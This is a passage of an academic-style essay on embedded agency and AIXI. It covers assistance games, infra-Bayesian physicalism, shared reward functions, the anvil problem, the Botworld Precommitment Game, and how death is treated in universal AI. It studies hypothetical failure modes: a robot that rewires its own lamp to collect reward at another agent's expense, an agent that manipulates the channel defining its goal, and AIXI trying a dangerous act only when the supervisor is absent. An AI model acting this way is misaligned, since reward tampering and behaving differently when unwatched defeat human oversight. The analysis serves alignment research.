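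Repeating the game can help. Suppose both agents choose 7 until one goes lower, and then both choose 0 forever. An agent that goes lower gains 1 once and loses 7 in every later round, which isn't worth it if each round counts for more than an eighth as much as the one before. AIXI interacts with its world over many steps, so a pair of AIXIs could play this way if each expected it of the other. But both choosing 0 forever is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so they still have to choose between equilibria, as with the two markets.

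### A reward function that only one party knows

A designer who can't write down the right reward might make the person part of the team. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a robot with identical payoffs. The reward is

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where *s* is the state of the world, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start. The robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. Both see the state and each other's actions. Games of this kind are now usually called assistance games.

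The robot's policy depends only on the states and actions it has seen, not on its reward. Unlike in the example of the scale under the basket, the robot therefore has no reward signal to tamper with. Since θ is fixed before the game begins, the robot also can't gain by changing what the human wants, and it can do well only by finding out what θ is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ anywhere between 0 and 1.

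Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples, and assumes the human simply chose the better option, concludes that θ is below one half. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

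In the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). A human acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither aim appears in the reward function. This depends on treating the human as a player, because a human modelled as part of the robot's environment, with fixed behaviour, could not choose to teach.

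Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, which is much easier than the general problem for two agents with private information. The reduction assumes that the human and robot can agree on their policies before the human learns θ. They acknowledge that this is infeasible in practice, and leave to future work how two independent players would arrive at matching policies. An assistance game is a common-payoff game, so it can have the same problem as the crate example. If the human teaches by one convention and the robot interprets by another, they may fail even though both are trying to maximise θ's reward.

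### Who the human is

Cole Wyeth raised a different objection in 2026, in his defence of AIXI as a model for safety research. The definition of an assistance game takes the two parties as basic elements of the world, listing a human with a set of actions and a θ. Wyeth thinks this is reasonable if a designated terminal or some other built-in channel fills the human's role in the theory. But then somebody has to say what utility function the terminal has, when the terminal is itself an object in the world. He considers this the biggest open problem for assistance games, and thinks their starting assumptions tend to hide it.

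As with valuing apples, the difficulty is that none of AIXI's programs has a part labelled "human". Suppose the robot receives its instructions from a keyboard in the orchard. The farmer usually types, but her son sometimes does, a branch could fall on the keys, and the robot could press them itself. If θ is whatever best explains the keystrokes, the robot can influence θ, much as AIXI can influence the scale. If θ is what the farmer wants, the robot needs a rule that identifies the farmer in every program that might describe its world, including programs that represent her in ways nobody anticipated. A theorem of computability theory implies that no general procedure can reliably determine such facts from an arbitrary program.

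A defender of assistance games can reply that every model takes something as given. Game theory is useful even though it starts with a list of players, and the result about teaching holds wherever the robot can tell who its human is. Household robots might do that well enough without a definition that covers every possible world. This is a fair defence of the model as an account of how people and robots should communicate, but a weaker defence of it as a safety guarantee, because a guarantee would have to cover a capable robot's mistakes about who its human is.

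AIXI avoids this difficulty only because its goal is the number in its percepts, whatever that number measures. Wyeth mentions assistance games as something that might be repaired, and the long-term plan he has most confidence in is similar. It calls for a system that does little damage while it repeatedly asks for clarification of its goals, and that system would also need to know whom to ask.

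## Two agents with the same reward function but different histories

AIXI's goal is a number in its own percepts, which makes the goal easy to state for one agent but hard to compare between two. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), an Alignment Forum essay that presents mathematics by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, argues that "the same rewards" has no ready meaning for Cartesian agents. A Cartesian agent's reward function takes a sequence of the agent's own actions and observations and returns a number. For two agents, this gives

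$$u_1 : (A_1 \times O_1)^* \to \mathbb{R} \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2 : (A_2 \times O_2)^* \to \mathbb{R}$$

where *A* and *O* are the sets of actions and observations available to each agent, and the star stands for sequences of any length. A function's domain is the set of inputs it accepts, and two functions can be equal only if they have the same domain. A robot with wheels and a camera has different actions and observations from a farmer with hands and eyes. Their reward functions therefore can't be equal, however well the two work together.

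The essay treats this as a serious complication. Alignment means building an AI whose goals match people's, and stating that problem precisely requires defining what it means for two agents to have the same rewards. Giving both agents the same kind of body helps only a little. Two robots of the same model have the same *A* and *O*, so *u*₁ = *u*₂ at least makes sense, but it may not be what their designer wanted.

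### Two robots with a lamp each

Suppose a red robot and a blue robot each carry a lamp that lights up when the robot receives a reward of 1. Each robot's camera shows only its own lamp. Both robots have the same function *u*, which counts the steps on which the camera shows a lit lamp. The possible values in a single step are as follows.

| Lamps lit | *u* for the red robot | *u* for the blue robot | Value if both want the red lamp lit |
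|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is only one battery, the robots compete for it, because the same reward function gives them different goals. The function refers to whichever agent applies it, as the word "my" refers to whoever is speaking. For both robots to want the red lamp lit, they need different functions of their histories. The red robot can keep counting lit lamps in its camera image, but the blue robot has to infer the state of the red lamp from something else, such as a reflection on the basket.

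The designer could instead connect both lamps to one transmitter, which sends both robots the same number. Their rewards would then be equal only while the wiring is unchanged, whereas a common-payoff game makes them equal by definition. Suppose the lamps light on half of the steps when both robots pick apples, and on a quarter when only one does. The red robot can spend one step, without reward, connecting its own lamp to a battery that keeps it lit. With *n* steps left, its expected reward is *n*/2 from picking and *n* − 1 from rewiring, so it rewires whenever more than two steps remain. The blue robot's expected reward then falls from *n*/2 to roughly *n*/4.

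Up to that point, the two robots had received equal rewards at every step, so no one could tell from the rewards whether they had a common goal or two private ones. The red robot's battery works like a delusion box that affects only one agent, whereas tampering with the transmitter would raise both rewards equally.

### Why a translation needs a common model

A natural repair is to translate between the histories, so that a lit lamp in the red robot's camera corresponds to a certain reflection in the blue robot's. But the histories alone don't determine this translation. It depends on where the robots stand, how light travels, and whether somebody is holding up a mirror. In other words, it requires a model of a world that contains both robots. Given such a model, the robots can share a function *v*(*s*) of the state of the world, which each estimates from its own history:

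$$u_i(h_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[v(s) \mid h_i\big]$$

This works if both robots use the same set of states and start with the same beliefs about them.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy explains the problem with two AIXIs' beliefs using Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, under which agents who start with the same prior can't knowingly go on disagreeing. Two AIXIs don't share a prior in this sense because, although they may weigh programs by the same rule, each applies it to programs that output its own percepts. Such a program needs the laws of the world and also bridge rules, which locate the agent's camera in that world and turn what is there into pixels.

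Suppose two models of the orchard, A and B, are equally simple apart from their bridge rules. Locating the red robot's camera takes 300 bits in A and 310 in B, while locating the blue robot's takes 310 in A and 300 in B. Before either robot has observed anything, the red robot favours A by 2¹⁰ to 1, about a thousand to one, and the blue robot favours B by the same ratio.

Kosoy describes an extreme case that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out. Agents in some other universe might simulate an AI of ours and write its simulated inputs where a short rule is enough to locate them. If this shortens the bridge rules by a hundred bits, the AI considers the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as it otherwise would. A person looking at the same evidence from outside the AI would have no reason to agree.

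The essay gives the example of a Cartesian agent that assigns far too much credence to the idea that a fundamental constant of physics will double if every pixel in its camera turns the same colour. The agent treats the pixels as basic inputs, so it can state the idea briefly. In the language of physics, the same law would be extremely long, because it would have to describe a camera, which is a very complicated object.

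### Defining losses over computations

Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which actions and observations are no longer basic. It starts from two sets, Γ (gamma) and Φ (phi). Each element of Γ is a computational universe, which assigns an output to every program under consideration. In one computational universe 7 × 9 is 63, and in another it is 16. Only one computational universe is right throughout, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations can't tell which. Even a program that never halts gets an output, which is harmless because nothing physical can contradict it. Each element of Φ is a physical universe, a complete history of everything that exists, described in terms of particles, fields or whatever else a hypothesis uses.

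A hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical world and the outputs of programs. For example, if a computer in the orchard runs a program, the number on its screen depends on the program's output. The belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set, where loss is reward with the sign reversed. Like the incomplete models proposed as an alternative to a common oracle, such a belief can leave some questions entirely open.

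Next, the agent determines which programs a physical universe runs. It supposes that a program outputs 0 and works out what the physical world would look like, then does the same for an output of 1. If the world looks the same either way, nothing in it depends on the program, and the agent has no reason to think the program is running. If the two cases have no physical outcome in common, the program is certainly running.

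In between, the amount of overlap matters. Suppose the screen shows the program's true output 90% of the time and the wrong digit otherwise. If the program outputs 0, the screen shows 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. If it outputs 1, those probabilities are swapped. Adding the smaller probability for each digit gives an overlap of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the program is running with a probability of at least 0.8. The agent must leave the program's output open to make this comparison, so a single probability distribution isn't enough.

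The bridge transform is Kosoy's general version of this procedure. For each physical history, it gives beliefs about α, the set of computational universes that the history leaves open. If 7 × 9 is 63 in every member of α, something in that history has computed it, perhaps a calculator, a farmer doing mental arithmetic, or 63 apples laid out in seven rows of nine. If 7 × 9 is 63 in some members of α and 16 in others, nothing in the history depends on the answer.

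The agent's loss is a function *L*(γ, α), where γ is the true computational universe and belongs to α. Roughly, γ gives the outputs of programs, and α determines which programs are running. Neither refers to anyone's camera or motors, or to any particular physics. The loss functions of agents that consider the same programs therefore have the same domain, and two such agents have the same loss function exactly when *L*₁ = *L*₂. A list of programs, unlike a list of sensors, doesn't depend on an agent's body.

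In this picture, the agent is one more program, which takes a history as input and returns an action. If the universe a hypothesis describes runs this program with a lit lamp in its input, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a lit lamp.

### The lamps and the apples again

A selfish agent in this theory wants the universe to run the agent's source code on certain inputs, such as those that show a lit lamp. If the red and blue robots run different programs, their loss functions are unequal because they refer to different source code. The definition then correctly implies that the robots have no common goal.

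If the robots run the same program, their loss functions are equal, and under the original theory they have no reason to fight over the battery. The theory has no notion of how many copies of a program are running. Kosoy argues that nobody can say where one copy ends and the next begins. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is much less clear whether one machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors is running one copy or two. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that the original theory covered only selfish agents that care about their best-off copy. For such agents, one lit lamp is as good as two, whichever robot carries it. This will seem odd to anyone who expected each robot to care about its own lamp.

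A goal about apples is harder to express. The loss function can't refer to apples in Φ, because each hypothesis has its own Φ, and a rule for finding apples in all of them would be another bridge rule. In her example of an agent that wants paperclips, Kosoy chooses a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined. The agent then wants the universe to run computations that simulate this physics with many paperclips in it. For an apple-picking robot designed this way, a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of an orchard would satisfy the goal as well as a real orchard.

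Kosoy told AXRP that one may find this objectionable, or liberating because it no longer matters whether we live in a simulation. The farmer would presumably object, having wanted to sell the apples. Someone also still has to define an apple, and defining a farmer instead is much the same task as finding the human in an assistance game.

### Why more computation was always better

The original theory restricts loss functions in a way that Kosoy calls its weirdest and most controversial feature. Under the monotonicity principle, a loss may never increase because more programs are running. Take one program that amounts to a happy person's life, *H*, and another that amounts to the life of someone who wishes not to exist, *S*. Then

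$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(H\text{ only}) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(S\text{ only}) \ge L(\text{both})$$

Most people would prefer *H* alone to both, but the principle doesn't allow it. Under it, an empty universe is always the worst possible one, and adding a separate world full of misery can never make things worse. This is a severe problem for a theory meant to define when an AI and a person have the same goals. If the farmer minds that *S* is running, the principle rules out her loss function, so the AI can't share it.

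The restriction follows from the bridge transform, which can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. Any description of the physical world may be a coarse version of a finer one. Kosoy suggests that there might be still smaller things beneath the quantum fields, and that people might be suffering in computations made of them. Since the agent judges its policies by the worst case, in which *S* is running whatever the agent does, a dislike of *S* can't affect its decisions.

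The 2025 essay removes the restriction with a second, "conservative" bridge transform. For example, if there is one program, whose output is 1 or 2, and the physical world has only one possible state, nothing in that world can depend on the output. The original transform allows α = {1, 2}, which means the program isn't running, but it also allows {1} and {2}, which mean it is running in some hidden detail. The conservative transform starts from the possibilities with the largest α, where the fewest computations are running. Here it leaves only {1, 2}, so the agent is sure the program isn't running, and a preference that *S* should not run can now guide its actions.

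The one condition that remains from the original theory is that a hypothesis can't specify a computation's result with certainty unless something in the world computes it. The agent may still know something about the result. For example, it might conclude that an experience would be unpleasant without simulating a person who has it.

Under the original transform, an agent that narrows its beliefs can only rule possibilities out. The conservative transform loses this useful property, as the essay shows in a footnote. If the agent in the example with one physical state learns that the output is 1, the conservative transform gives α = {1}, so the program is running, although the agent was certain just before that it wasn't. The worry about hidden detail also remains, because the conservative transform sets such detail aside without showing that it doesn't exist.

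According to the essay, the biggest remaining gap is the lack of a learning theory. Nobody has proved bounds on how much worse a physicalist agent does than one that knew the truth from the start. Kosoy expected simple bounds to be provable when the agent can find out by experiment, with almost no loss, which universe it is in.

### Keeping the boundary and valuing the world

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* offers another way to give agents a common domain. It keeps the Cartesian boundary but describes what is on both sides of it. The environment has states *E*, the agent has internal states *I*, and actions *A* and observations *O* pass between them. The agent chooses each action based on its internal state, and each new observation changes that state.

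A utility function can apply to any of these four sets. The lamp robots have utility over observations, and an agent of this kind might build itself a virtual reality. An agent that cares only about feeling happy has utility over its internal states, and might put wires in its own head. But an agent can also have utility over *E*, and use its observations only as evidence of which state the environment is in.

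The different-domains argument fails for agents of this last kind. The robot and the farmer have different actions and observations, but both can have the same function *U*: *E* → ℝ. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* addresses agents that care about things they don't observe, and argues that their reward is still ultimately a function of their own actions and observations. That is true of the estimate 𝔼[*v*(*s*) | *h*], which each agent computes from its own history. But the estimate depends on the history only because the agent doesn't know the state. If both agents learned the state, they would give it the same value.

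The argument is stronger against the assumption that both agents have the same *E*. For its example of a paperclip maximiser, *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* defines *E* as all the ways the universe could be, which nobody can write down in full. It also describes Alice, who has a utility function over three-dimensional states, then discovers that the world has four dimensions. Her function doesn't accept four-dimensional states as input. If the farmer thinks in three dimensions and the robot in four, their utility functions again have different domains, this time because their models differ.

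Alice's solution is a conditional utility function, which applies to three-dimensional states only as long as she believes the world has three dimensions. Once she stops believing this, she works out a new function. But two agents that started with the same function might replace it with different ones.

It is also hard to check whether two agents share a goal of this kind. Alice's refusal to enter a perfect virtual reality suggests that she cares about the world itself, but an agent that cared only about observations, and strongly disliked the observation of entering a virtual reality, would also refuse. A designer who watches two robots pick apples and leave the wiring alone might guess that they value apples, since that is the simpler explanation, but would have to look inside them to be sure.

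### Rewards that an agent can find out

Utility over hidden states can also leave an agent with nothing to learn from. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example with two states that always look the same, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. One action leads to the good state and another to the bad one, but the agent doesn't know which action is which and can't find out by experiment. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, it expects a reward of 0.5 per step forever, whereas an agent that knew the right action would get 1.

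The proposed remedy is to define a state by its observable consequences. An "instrumental state" consists of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe after anything it might do. Under mild conditions, for every reward function over such states there is an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward when the experiment began. The experiment may be destructive. In one illustration, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the agent look inside, but also sets off machinery that ruins the paperclips. The agent can value paperclips it mostly doesn't see, and it doesn't need a list of all the ways the universe could be.

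This remedy loses the common domain, because the theory builds every state from one fixed set of actions and one fixed set of observations. The robot and the farmer therefore have different instrumental states, and even two robots of the same model each use "my lamp" to refer to a different lamp. The original argument holds in full against this kind of reward, even though the agent cares about things it doesn't observe.

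For two robots from one workshop, the simplest solution is to install the same model of the orchard and the same function *v* in both. This works as long as the model is good enough and neither robot replaces it. A designer can't do the same for a robot and a farmer, because nobody can read the farmer's *E* out of her head. Physicalism has an advantage here, since its domain doesn't have to come from either party's model of the world. Kosoy thinks facts about which programs run, and what they output, could also give a person and an AI a common subject matter when the AI is supposed to report honestly what it knows.

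Two agents with the same *L* can still have different beliefs about the world, so they may work against each other, like the robots when only one of them had seen the basket tip over. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in one universe would satisfy a version of Aumann's agreement theorem, because none of them treats its own point of view as special. She had not proved this at the time of the interview.

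## The falling anvil: an agent that cannot represent its own destruction

A physicalist agent is one of the programs its universe runs, so it can consider what would happen if the universe stopped running it, whereas AIXI can't. Suppose the computer that runs AIXI for the red robot sits in a metal case on the robot's back (although no computer could actually run it), and an anvil sits on a shelf in the farmer's shed. AIXI can predict how the anvil would fall on the case and what the case would look like afterwards. But its formula has a maximum over actions at every future step, so AIXI plans as if it will still be choosing actions after the blow, with its memory and reasoning intact.

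*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents this anvil problem as a dialogue between Rob, who combines Yudkowsky's arguments with Bensinger's own, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience after the anvil hits it. Rob answers that this depends on its history. If AIXI has only ever seen a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view once the lens is gone.

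Xia also suggests a sensor that reads the state of AIXI's own circuits. Rob replies that AIXI would learn to predict the sensor's readings but would still assume that its future actions come from updating on its present memories.

### How much weight the fatal hypothesis gets

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that come close to the truth by returning a reward of 0 at every step after the crash, whatever the agent does. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that such programs will get too little weight. Every run of zeros in AIXI's past has ended, so a program that reproduces this past and then switches to zeros forever needs an extra rule. At least one shorter program leaves out that rule and carries on as before. Rob compares this to a person who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast one morning, but who wouldn't conclude that the universe will cease to exist at the next attempt.

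A small calculation shows when the extra rule matters. Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step and has *n* steps left. It could drop the anvil on its case to shake out some dust, which would gain it 0.5 once if the blow is harmless and cost it all its remaining reward if the blow is fatal. If the fatal program is *k* bits longer than the harmless one, and only these two matter, AIXI drops the anvil when

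$$n < 2^k$$

With a difference of 10 bits, it does so if fewer than 1,024 steps remain, and with 20 bits the limit is about a million steps. A long horizon makes AIXI more careful here, although it made AIXI more prone to tamper with its reward channel. Programs that predict a large, lasting gain from the crash would weaken this caution.

The fatal program may not be the longer one. Suppose the shortest program that fits a rich history simulates the orchard and prints whatever signal comes down the camera's cable. A crushed camera sends nothing, so here a program that predicts survival would need an extra rule. Bensinger thinks a simpler program could always imitate the physical account of the past and then depart from it, but the dialogue doesn't prove this. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI's failures as an embedded agent "commonly asserted" and try to prove them, mainly for a variant that predicts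 its own actions as well as its percepts.

### A game that requires new source code

Even a correct forecast of zeros helps AIXI only when the damage shows up in its percepts. In 2014 Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, designed the Precommitment Game, in which the agent's hardware matters in another way. The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where each robot carries its program in memory registers that other robots can read.

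The player's robot starts in the left of two cells with an item worth $1. A second robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with an item worth $100. After five steps, the player scores the value of everything that robots in the left cell are carrying. Omega is willing to give up its item, but only if the player's robot has visibly committed itself to giving up its own. Simulating the other robot's whole program would be too much work, so Omega reads only its first eight registers. It accepts the trade if they contain a short, standard program that will drop the item on the next step. To win, the player's robot has to:

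1. move to the right cell, where Omega can inspect it;
2. overwrite its first eight registers with the required program;
3. drop the $1 item while Omega drops the $100 item;
4. pick up the $100 item;
5. return to the left cell.

A small program written for the purpose does this easily. Soares then imagines installing AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable variant, in the robot. The input register supplies its percepts, its actions go to the output register, and the game repeats for as long as it needs to learn. AIXI*tl* can write only to the output register, so the second move isn't among its actions and it never gets the $100, even by accident. A full AIXI would fail for the same reason in a version of Botworld that could run it.

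To avoid the possible objection that letting an opponent read the agent's code is unfair, Soares gives a second game in which Omega only measures the robot's heat. Both players get 2 if they cooperate. The robot can get 3, leaving Omega with 0, if it finds a way to exploit Omega's cooperation, but finding one takes a lot of computing. If Omega defects, both get 1. A cautious Omega defects whenever the robot heats up. AIXI*tl* works through a vast number of programs at every step, whatever action it then takes, so it always heats up and gets 1, while an agent that could pause its computation would get 2.

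The designer could connect AIXI*tl*'s output to all the robot's registers. But the first action might replace AIXI*tl* with another program, and the theorems about AIXI*tl* would no longer apply. One critic proposed a safer connection, in which the robot saves a backup, runs whatever program AIXI*tl* has produced, and then restores the backup. Each action is then a complete program for a robot, and AIXI*tl* could learn to write one that satisfies Omega. It would still have no control over the backup and would not know that the robot it programs also runs AIXI*tl*. A designer can turn any particular side effect of the hardware into an action this way, if they have thought of that side effect beforehand.

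Another critic pointed out that people can't rewrite their brains at will or stop giving off heat either. This is a good answer to the claim that the game shows AIXI*tl* to be less intelligent than a person. Soares made the narrower point that a much smaller program beats AIXI*tl* inside Botworld, so Hutter's guarantee about its performance no longer holds.

### Learning from pain, and from another machine

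Xia's first remedy for the anvil problem is punishment. Hutter suggested that a person could watch AIXI and press a reward button when it does well. That person could also lower the reward whenever the robot starts to lift the anvil. AIXI generalises extremely well, so after painful near misses with eight dangers it should recognise the ninth, even if it doesn't understand what death is.

Rob replies that AIXI would be learning what its supervisor considers dangerous. If it expects the supervisor to overlook an unfamiliar hazard, it expects no punishment and has no reason to stay away. Brief punishments also teach it to fear only brief punishments, so it may still try the anvil if it suspects a large reward will follow. To prevent this, the punishment AIXI expects would have to be about as large as all the reward it could still collect. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a supervisor can take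 away at most one point per step, so a punishment of that size would have to last almost to the end of AIXI's horizon. Finally, the problem with the magic box and the camera recurs, with punishment in place of reward. AIXI will notice that punishments come when the supervisor's hand is on the button, and may test the anvil when nobody is there.

But people also rely on pain. In a later discussion, a critic of the argument for a special anvil problem described people who are born unable to feel it. Some jump off roofs to impress their friends, and others walk on an injured foot until infection kills them. Most people's caution around heavy objects may come more from pain than from a correct theory of how the brain produces the mind. An AIXI specialist argued that any learning agent, whether or not it knows its own algorithm, may do something fatal before learning that it is fatal.

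People can also learn from what happens to others. Someone who sees an anvil crush a stranger's skull can infer that an anvil would crush their own. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, an AIXI that watches an identical machine being crushed can't make the same inference, because it doesn't regard itself as one of the machines. The other machine's destruction is just another percept to AIXI, which continues to receive percepts afterward.

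A reader of the dialogue proposed a better experiment, in which several AIXI*tl* machines share a room with cameras and mirrors, and each receives the others' percepts as well as its own. A program that has to reproduce all these streams can be shorter if it uses one rule for every machine instead of a separate rule for each. If an anvil then falls on one machine and its stream turns to garbage, the shared rule predicts garbage for any machine under an anvil, which gives the survivors a good reason to keep away from anvils.

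This seems right about percepts, and an agent may need nothing more to avoid anvils. But each survivor would still expect to keep choosing actions while its percepts were garbage. It would also learn nothing about damage that changes its decisions but leaves its percepts clear.

### When something overrides the agent's actions

Wyeth discusses this kind of damage in an essay about free will. He reports that Hutter has always insisted AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and generally got along fine. The two disagreed for some time, until they found they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after something overrides its actions.

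Suppose an engineer holds a magnet to the robot's computer, and the motors receive R although AIXI's formula picked L. The definition of AIXI as an optimal policy doesn't specify what AIXI should do next, because AIXI would never have produced this history. One natural extension is to accept R as the action taken and continue optimally from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over the controller from a friend who has been playing a video game badly, where the friend's mistakes aren't evidence about the rules of the game.

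Under Wyeth's alternative, AIXI ignores the record of its actions. It works out from its percepts what it would have chosen at each earlier step and treats those choices as the actions it took.

| Step | Formula picks | Camera shows the arm doing | Action on record, first version | Action on record, Wyeth's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no magnet | L | L | L | L |
| 2, magnet | L | R | R | L |
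| 3, no magnet | L | L | L | L |

In the first version, the action R led to the movement R, so there was no mismatch to explain. In Wyeth's version, the action L led to the movement R, but only when a magnet was near the computer. The programs that remain have to account for this, and the simplest explanation is that magnets interfere with the computer.

Wyeth proves that an agent of this kind, when subject to interference, receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as an ordinary AIXI whose world includes the interference. If a program can compute the interference, that world is in AIXI's hypothesis class, and AIXI can learn to deal with the interference like any other hazard. Once AIXI learns that a magnet briefly changes its actions, it can infer that an anvil might change them permanently, perhaps with 0 reward from then on.

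The agent ends up with correct beliefs about when it controls the arm. The physics of the computer determines what the arm does, but Wyeth argues that no program in AIXI's class can predict AIXI's choices perfectly from physics, so the agent doesn't conclude that its choices never matter. The hypothesis that the arm does what AIXI chooses is exactly right whenever nobody interferes, so it gains weight in those conditions.

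Fox's Alignment Forum post *Anvil Problem* notes the argument that a redefinition like this may solve the problem in practice. For it to work, engineers must first tamper with the computer harmlessly, and the agent must be able to see its own movements. A real machine would only approximate AIXI, so if it later got more computing power, it would recompute its earlier choices more accurately and might mistake its old errors for interference. The redefinition also doesn't help with the Precommitment Game, where nobody overrides an action and the winning move isn't on the agent's list of actions.

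### Missing probability as death

In the hypotheses considered so far, some percept always follows the disaster, even if it is garbage. AIXI's hypothesis class also includes worlds in which no percept follows. For example, an environment may have only two possible percepts, a lit lamp with probability 0.5 and a dark lamp with probability 0.3. The missing 0.2 is the probability that no percept follows. A function whose probabilities may sum to less than 1 is called a semimeasure. AIXI needs semimeasures because no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop producing output.

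Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies at that step:

$$L_\nu = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid \text{history},\, a_t)$$

An agent dies, in this sense, when it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. Its policy needs the next percept to choose another action. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy has the same value in an environment where the agent can die this way as in one where death leads to a state with a reward of 0 forever. The agent therefore behaves as if death had a value of 0, although no one specified that value.

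In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can reverse the agent's preference between survival and death. Suppose the robot has ten steps left and can either keep working or step under a falling anvil, which ends its percepts at once.

| Range of rewards | Value of working | Value of the anvil |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 0 |
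| −1 to 0 | 10 × (−0.5) = −5 | 0 |

The subtraction lowers the value of working by 10 but leaves the value of death at 0, because a dead agent receives no reward to subtract from. Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never chooses certain death. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. This also affects Xia's remedy, because a supervisor who punishes the robot with negative rewards may lead it to expect a future worth less than 0, and it would then prefer the anvil.

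Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. The designers wouldn't have to specify a forbidden act that a clever agent might find a way around. But as Martin and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that seeks to end its own existence is itself dangerous, and giving it a safe way to do so is a hard design problem.

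### Why survival looks safer than it is

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate its chance of death, and its own survival biases the estimate. Suppose the robot works under an anvil on a fraying rope, and each day there is a 10% chance that the anvil falls and ends its percepts. AIXI compares this risky world with a safe one that gives the same percepts, but with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, which leaves no chance of death. If AIXI starts with equal belief in both, each day of survival multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9. It gives the risky world a probability of 26% after 10 days and about 0.5% after 50, even though the real danger is still 10% a day.

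Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky world, and the agent can't learn from it. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable risky world, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death tends to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes. Looking at other frayed ropes wouldn't help the robot tell these two worlds apart, since both predict the same observations while it survives.

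This confidence doesn't extend to risks the agent has never taken. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. If one action is always safe and another leads over a cliff, an AIXI that always takes the safe action gathers no evidence about the cliff, and may go on believing, correctly, that jumping would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

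*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* questions whether a program's missing probability should be interpreted as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match the agent's chance of dying. A program that stops producing output may have run out of predictions while the world continues. On this reading, the 0.2 missing from the lamp example expresses complete ignorance. The true probability of a lit lamp could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, and the agent considers every distribution that divides the missing 0.2 among the possible outcomes.

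To choose an action, the agent needs a single number from this set. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalised form of expected value. For the semimeasures here, it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. If rewards are never negative and 0 is among them, the result is the same as under the death interpretation, since the worst that could follow is 0 forever. With rewards from −1 to 0, the results differ. In the example above, the worst that could follow the anvil is −1 at each of ten steps, a total of −10, so the robot keeps working and gets −5. Under this interpretation, shifting all the rewards by a constant no longer changes the agent's choice.

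Wyeth and Hutter also describe a "perilous" environment in which the two interpretations give different results. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at step *t* are weighted by 2^(−*t*), so always taking action 1 is worth 1. An agent that always takes action 2 has a 2^(−*t*) probability of still receiving percepts at step *t*. The third line of the table below uses Solomonoff's method of rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

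| Treatment of the missing probability | Value of always taking action 2 |
|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, with the lowest possible reward of 1 assumed | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 2 |

Only the agent that treats the missing probability as death prefers action 1. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim their alternative is right. They point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether some form of rescaling has a better justification. The worst-case value does have a mathematical advantage, because a program can approximate it from below under fairly general conditions. This generally isn't possible for the value under the death interpretation with negative rewards.

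The perilous environment sends the same rewards in all three cases, and then it may stop sending any. The values differ because of the rule for missing rewards, which is part of the agent's definition. A reward can therefore come entirely from outside the agent's computation only while the signal keeps arriving, and AIXI must also assign a value to futures in which it stops.

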